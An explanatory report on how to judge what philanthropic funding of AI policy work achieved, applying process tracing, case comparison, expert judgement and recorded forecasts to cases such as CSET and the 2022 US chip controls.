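Public First Action spent about $100,000 on an advertisement for Representative Nikki Budzinski, who had written in a candidate survey that government oversight of AI was essential. The group may have been rewarding a view she already held. Leading the Future spent $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, although he had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. Campaign filings list donors, dates and amounts, but not what anyone said to a candidate, and they do not show that the money changed either candidate's position.

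On 19 April 2023, the month Open Philanthropy made its first gift to RAND, Jeff Alstott emailed a detailed plan for licensing AI developers to members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email and said the plan was not yet final.

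That September, Senator Mitt Romney said testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fear of AI, and Blumenthal and Hawley were promoting their own licensing framework. Blumenthal's office would not tell Politico whether his Horizon fellow was working on it. Politico did not report what any of the 40 staff had done with Alstott's licensing plan.

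## How much would have happened without the grants

Campaign filings and leaked emails show who tried to persuade politicians in Washington, but not what those politicians would have done otherwise. If Open Philanthropy had not funded a think tank like CSET, another donor might have done so. The government might also have adopted the same policies without such a think tank.

Evaluators judge what would have happened without a grant by testing rival explanations of a single case, comparing it with similar cases, asking experts, or checking forecasts recorded before the grant was paid.

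### Testing rival explanations

Evaluators call the first method process tracing. In *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation*, Bennett advises them to list every plausible explanation of an outcome and work out, for each, who would have told what to whom, when, and with what effect if it were true. They then look for evidence of those events, testing the favoured explanation as rigorously as its rivals.

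Some traces settle more than others. BetterEvaluation's *Process Tracing* distinguishes four tests:

- A "straw in the wind" lends an explanation some support without settling anything.
- A "hoop" test is one that an explanation must pass to stay in contention, though passing it proves little.
- A "smoking gun" strongly confirms an explanation, but its absence does little damage.
- A "doubly definitive" test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others.

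The timing is consistent with RAND having had a role in Biden's executive order, because its staff made their proposals before he signed it. Much stronger evidence would be a dated RAND draft containing unusual wording that nobody had used before and that later appeared in the order, but RAND's drafts are not public.

These tests are based on Bayes' theorem. The odds on an explanation after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the evidence if the explanation is true divided by its probability if the explanation is false.

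Matheny suggested the reporting threshold of 10^26 operations to Congress four months before it appeared in the order. As an illustration, if the match is set aside, there might be a 50% chance that RAND supplied the number. A match might be 80% likely if RAND supplied it and 30% likely if it didn't, since 10^26 was a natural round number. The likelihood ratio would then be 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, and the match would raise the probability that RAND supplied the number from 50% to 73%. If the number had been unusual, with only a 2% chance of a coincidental match, the ratio would be 40 and the probability would rise to 98%.

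Evidence that fits one explanation can still count against it if it fits a rival explanation better. The EU's stricter rules for the most powerful models match what The Future Society asked for, but Google and Microsoft also wanted to limit the rules to a few models, and they had far more meetings with legislators.

Bennett adds that many weak clues can together make a strong case, but that each further clue of the same kind adds less. So recollections of success from several members of one White House team add less than a single account of Treasury officials resisting that team.

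The starting odds in this method are usually guesses, and an evaluator who overlooks a real cause will give too much credit to the others. It also works better for explaining how a policy came about than for showing what would have happened otherwise. For example, Saif Khan helped design the chip controls, but if he had stayed out of government, a career official might have designed similar ones a year later.

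### Comparing similar cases

An evaluator can estimate CSET's effect on the chip controls by looking at similar countries without such a center, though there are few good comparisons. The Netherlands and Japan adopted related rules without a CSET of their own, but they did so under American pressure.

The first Trump administration cut off Huawei's supply of advanced chips in 2020, before anyone from CSET worked in the White House, so the government was able to restrict chip supplies without CSET's people there. But that measure was aimed at one company, and the 2022 rules covered all of China.

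EU member states agreed on weak rules for general-purpose AI in the AI Act 12 days before ChatGPT was released, and much stronger rules followed. But the Council wrote the earlier text and Parliament the later one, so some of the change may reflect differences between the two institutions rather than the effect of ChatGPT.

Luck can also mislead anyone comparing a few cases. In the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011, Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt described two large American campaigns that used similar methods. Health care reform became law in 2010, while a bill to limit carbon emissions never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt thought "dumb luck" might be the main reason the outcomes differed.

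### Asking experts

Teles and Schmitt concluded that evaluating advocacy is a craft. They compared the evaluator to an intelligence analyst, who weighs unreliable sources against each other and learns something even from lies. They advised funders to judge a whole portfolio over the longest possible period, and to assess organisations instead of individual campaigns, because it is almost impossible to tell what one project achieved.

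Open Philanthropy's repeated support for Matheny resembles this approach. CSET's pride in the staff it lost to the White House does too, since Teles and Schmitt noted that staff turnover can be a sign of success. They also wanted funders to ask whether a policy lasts. Trump revoked Biden's executive order within 15 months, while the chip controls have survived a change of president, though with large exceptions.

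Expert judgement can be biased. Teles and Schmitt warned that organisations competing for the same money judge each other too harshly, that friends are too generous, and that all advocates have reason to exaggerate their own importance. Friendship is a particular problem in AI policy, where funders, grantees and officials have often worked together. Outsiders also can't check a judgement when the reasons for it are private, as with Open Philanthropy's unnamed references for Matheny.

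### Forecasts recorded before a grant

A forecast written down in advance is harder to adjust afterwards. Open Philanthropy first experimented with numerical predictions in early 2016, according to its *Internal Forecasts*. *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) reports that its staff had made 2,850 predictions by March 2022. Of these, 1,345 had come due, and staff had marked 743 as true or false.

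Prieto measured the accuracy of forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The staff averaged 0.217, only somewhat better than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering 50%.

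Staff forecasts were fairly well calibrated: events they called 60% likely happened about 60% of the time. The exception was predictions made with more than 90% confidence, which came true only slightly more than half the time, but there were just eight of those. Staff were worse at telling in advance which events would happen. Prieto explained that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and acknowledged that they usually scored their own, which could bias the results in their favor.

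About half of these forecasts covered two years or less, and only 13% covered four years or more, whereas nearly four years passed between CSET's founding grant and the chip controls. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found it hard to learn much from old long-range forecasts, partly because they were often too vague to judge.

Prieto's examples concern what will happen after a grant, such as whether a grantee will hire analysts or open offices in two more countries. To measure the grant's effect, the funder would also need to know what would have happened without it, and nobody can check a forecast of that once the grant is paid. It would partly help to ask independent forecasters, before making a grant, how likely a policy is to be adopted by a certain date. Later evaluators could then start from an estimate made without hindsight.

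Open Philanthropy published no such forecast for CSET. Its internal file on the grant may contain some predictions, since larger grants tended to have more of them.

### What a chance of harm does to the price

Open Philanthropy gave the example of a $1 million grant with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit, which works out to $25,000 per expected unit. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm doubles the cost to $50,000 per expected unit of net benefit, so the direction of a grant's effect matters as much as its size.

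The cost per unit rises faster as the chance of harm grows. At a 30% chance, the grant is worth 40 − 30 = 10 units, at $100,000 each. At 40% it is worth nothing, and above that the funder would do better not to make the grant.

Muehlhauser wrote in a footnote that he had encountered this kind of uncertainty more often in AI governance than in some of the funder's other areas, such as technical research on AI safety. He thought even the governance work he most admired had presumably improved the odds of a good outcome only very slightly, and he was usually not quite sure it had improved them at all.

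### A worked estimate for the chip controls

The same kind of arithmetic can give a rough cost for CSET's part in the October 2022 controls. Every input below except the grant total is illustrative.

If the same controls would have arrived on time without CSET with probability *p*, and 24 months later otherwise, then CSET brought them forward by an average of 24 × (1 − *p*) months. Dividing the $101.92 million total of the three recorded grants by that number gives the cost of each month gained.

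| Chance of the same controls on time without CSET | Expected advance | Cost per month of advance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16.8 months | $6.1 million |
| 0.6 | 9.6 months | $10.6 million |
| 0.9 | 2.4 months | $42.5 million |

Someone who thinks CSET was decisive and someone who thinks it hardly mattered would therefore disagree about the price by a factor of about seven. The history of the controls makes both extremes hard to defend. Trump's measures against Huawei, and the presence of officials such as Christopher McGuire who had never worked at CSET, suggest a higher *p*. But only a small number of people pushed the plan through over the Treasury's opposition, which suggests a lower one.

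The assumed 24-month delay matters just as much. If the controls would have come only a year later without the grants, every price in the table doubles. A delay might also have mattered more in some months than in others, because Nvidia had only just put its H100 chip into full production when the rules came out.

All three prices are too high in one respect, because they count all of CSET's funding as the cost of a single policy. The money also paid for research on immigration, AI accidents and the Chinese military, and much of it went to work done after the rules came out in October 2022. At an average of about $14.6 million a year, Open Philanthropy would have given CSET roughly $55 million by then. If a fifth of that went to work on semiconductors (another guess), the relevant cost is about $11 million, and the middle estimate falls from $10.6 million a month to about $1.1 million.

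Other adjustments raise the price. The Hewlett Foundation and other donors also supported CSET, and taxpayers paid the officials who wrote the rules. The table also leaves out the chance that another donor would have founded a similar centre. If that chance was one in four, the middle estimate falls from 9.6 months to 7.2.

None of this shows that the controls were worth having. Someone who thinks they made war more likely or sped up China's own chip industry would read the table as the cost of each month of harm. The row with the lowest cost would then be the worst, because it implies that each dollar did the most damage.

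People who are unsure whether the controls do good or harm can combine the two calculations. Suppose that each month of earlier controls has a 60% chance of doing one unit of good and a 40% chance of doing one unit of harm. A month is then worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 units on average, and the 9.6 months in the middle row are worth 1.92. Dividing the full $101.92 million by 1.92 gives a cost of about $53 million per unit, five times what it would be if the controls were certain to do good. This uncertainty affects the result almost as much as the whole range of *p* in the table, and better evidence about CSET's influence would not reduce it.

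### The American, British and European cases compared

*Process Tracing Innovations in Practice* (2023), a paper on international development projects, recommends a "middle path" that combines evidence tests with rubrics, which are written scales for making judgements consistent. The table below applies that approach to the main cases, using the same questions for each. The ratings measure how well the evidence shows that funded people changed the policy, whether for better or worse.

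| Case | Main rival causes | Dated mechanism | Testimony from insiders | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls, 2022 | Trump's earlier controls, fear of China's military | Yes, from CSET's reports to its former staff's work in the White House | Yes, from many officials, including some outside the group | Strong |
| US executive order, 2023 | ChatGPT, AI companies' voluntary promises | Yes, for the reporting rules, which followed RAND's testimony | Yes, since RAND acknowledged helping, but White House drafters have said little | Moderate for the reporting rules, weak for the rest |
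| UK taskforce and institute, 2023 | ChatGPT, warnings from scientists, Sunak's own interest | Yes, for how the taskforce tested models, but not for the decision to focus on safety | Some, mostly about Sunak and the companies | Moderate for the testing, weak for the decision |
| EU AI Act, 2021 to 2023 | ChatGPT, consumer and rights groups, company lobbying | Partial, since proposals came before similar drafts but had other possible sources | No negotiator seems to have credited a funded group in public | Weak |

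The release of ChatGPT could also explain every case except the first, the chip controls. OpenAI released it almost eight weeks after those controls, so they cannot be explained by the public excitement that led ministers and legislators to take up AI in 2023. Few people outside a small group of specialists were pressing for such controls in 2021, which is a better reason to credit CSET's former staff than the similarity between CSET's reports and the rules, especially as the rules on chips went well beyond what CSET had recommended.

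The British government had made AI safety a priority by mid-June 2023, when its technology department had one specialist in advanced AI. The researchers who arrived later could shape the tests but could not have caused that decision. Some of the network's members may have influenced it from outside, for example through the public statement on extinction, but so may company heads and famous scientists.

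The case for influence is weakest in Brussels, even though it has the fullest collection of drafts and lobbying papers. Several groups had different reasons for wanting developers to take responsibility for their models, so a clause that satisfied one usually satisfied others. An official's account of why negotiators chose a particular wording would be better evidence than another set of matching drafts.

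A weak rating means there is little evidence of influence, but the actual influence may have been larger than the evidence shows. FLI, for example, may have changed minds in conversations that nobody recorded. The ratings also don't account for cost, so a small Brussels group with a weak rating might still have achieved more per euro than CSET did.

### The funder's view of its record

In its own reviews, the funder credits its AI policy work with less influence than its critics do. Berger called progress on AI policy in 2024 "disappointing". California's governor had vetoed the state's main AI safety bill, the Senate's 2023 forums had led to no meaningful legislation, and opponents of regulation had organised better than Berger had predicted. He wondered whether safety advocates had contributed to the backlash through avoidable mistakes, and mentioned that the first version of the California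 bill had turned some influential people against regulation. If he was right, some advocacy did the kind of harm represented by the 20% in Muehlhauser's example.

A year later, Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) listed the organisation's biggest wins. It names two housing reforms, in New York and California. On AI, it claims that the funder "jumpstarted the field of AI safety and security" from 2015, but it mentions neither chip controls nor any other AI law. Coefficient Giving may doubt that it deserves credit for such policies, or it may prefer not to take credit for controversial ones. A claim to have built a field is also easier to defend, since the field was tiny when the grants began and few other philanthropists were interested.

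According to the letter, the funder has traditionally tried to make the last dollar in each area do about the same amount of good, and moved money between areas when it didn't. Applying this method strictly means comparing a think tank with a malaria charity, whose results others can count. That comparison would require estimates like those above, which involve guesswork.

Coefficient Giving has made a bolder claim about one grantee, the Institute for Progress. In *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026), it praised the institute for an "incredible track record of counterfactual policy impact" but did not explain how it had measured that impact. Watney had helped to run the institute, so the funder was praising both an organization it had funded early and its own new executive.

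### The dispute over scoring grants

In June 2025 the head of a Washington advocacy group criticised the methods of five AI safety funders, including Open Philanthropy, at length on the Effective Altruism Forum. Major AI safety funders had declined to fund the group, which then had to close. The critic wrote that none of the five scored most AI governance applications against formal criteria, and that hardly any of their AI staff had worked as grantmakers outside the effective altruism movement.

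The critic had helped to run competitions for homelessness funding, in which judges awarded points on a published scale. A housing programme could earn up to eight points, for instance, for providing as many apartments as it had promised. Open Philanthropy gave no scores in its rejection letter. It wrote that the group's counterfactual impact fell short of the bar for organisations that lobby, but did not explain where the bar was or how it had measured the impact.

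The critic proposed that funders publish weighted criteria, score each application, and explain in writing whenever they overrule a score. A funder that gives more than $100 million a year to AI governance could probably do this with two or three extra staff. The critic's obvious grievance doesn't make the proposal wrong.

Grantmakers gave several replies, some in earlier conversations that the critic reported. One worried that advocates would try to maximize their scores, for example by arranging hundreds of useless meetings with congressional staff. The critic answered that a funder could score the quality of meetings too. Another grantmaker had once liked the idea of measuring grants in "micro-dooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think that reliable estimates were too difficult and that funders mostly had to rely on their best judgement.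 Someone at the Long-Term Future Fund, a smaller funder, said the fund deliberately employed people with different principles.

Some funders use partly formal criteria, so the claim that none exist is also a little too strong. Open Philanthropy publishes a list of considerations for AI governance grants, including an applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness, although it weighs them "holistically". The Long-Term Future Fund's managers score applications from −5 to +5 and fund those whose average passes a threshold, but each manager decides what the scores mean. By 2022 Open Philanthropy also had years of recorded forecasts, which many foundations that use rubrics may lack.

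Teles and Schmitt would side with the grantmakers on the main point, since they warned that formal measures can make advocacy evaluation look more objective than it is. A points system works for apartments because anyone can count them, but points for "counterfactual impact" would still depend on somebody's guess at *p*. Writing that guess down is still useful, because applicants can dispute it, colleagues can compare it with their own, and the funder can review it after the policy has passed or failed.

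Coefficient Giving has since moved towards quicker decisions. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it says it expects to commit more than $1 billion to its AI safety and security work in 2026, up from $351 million in 2025. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the funder approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. It is hurrying because it believes that transformative AI could arrive within a few years and that money spent late may do much less good. But shorter investigations leave its staff less time to write down what they think would happen without the grant.
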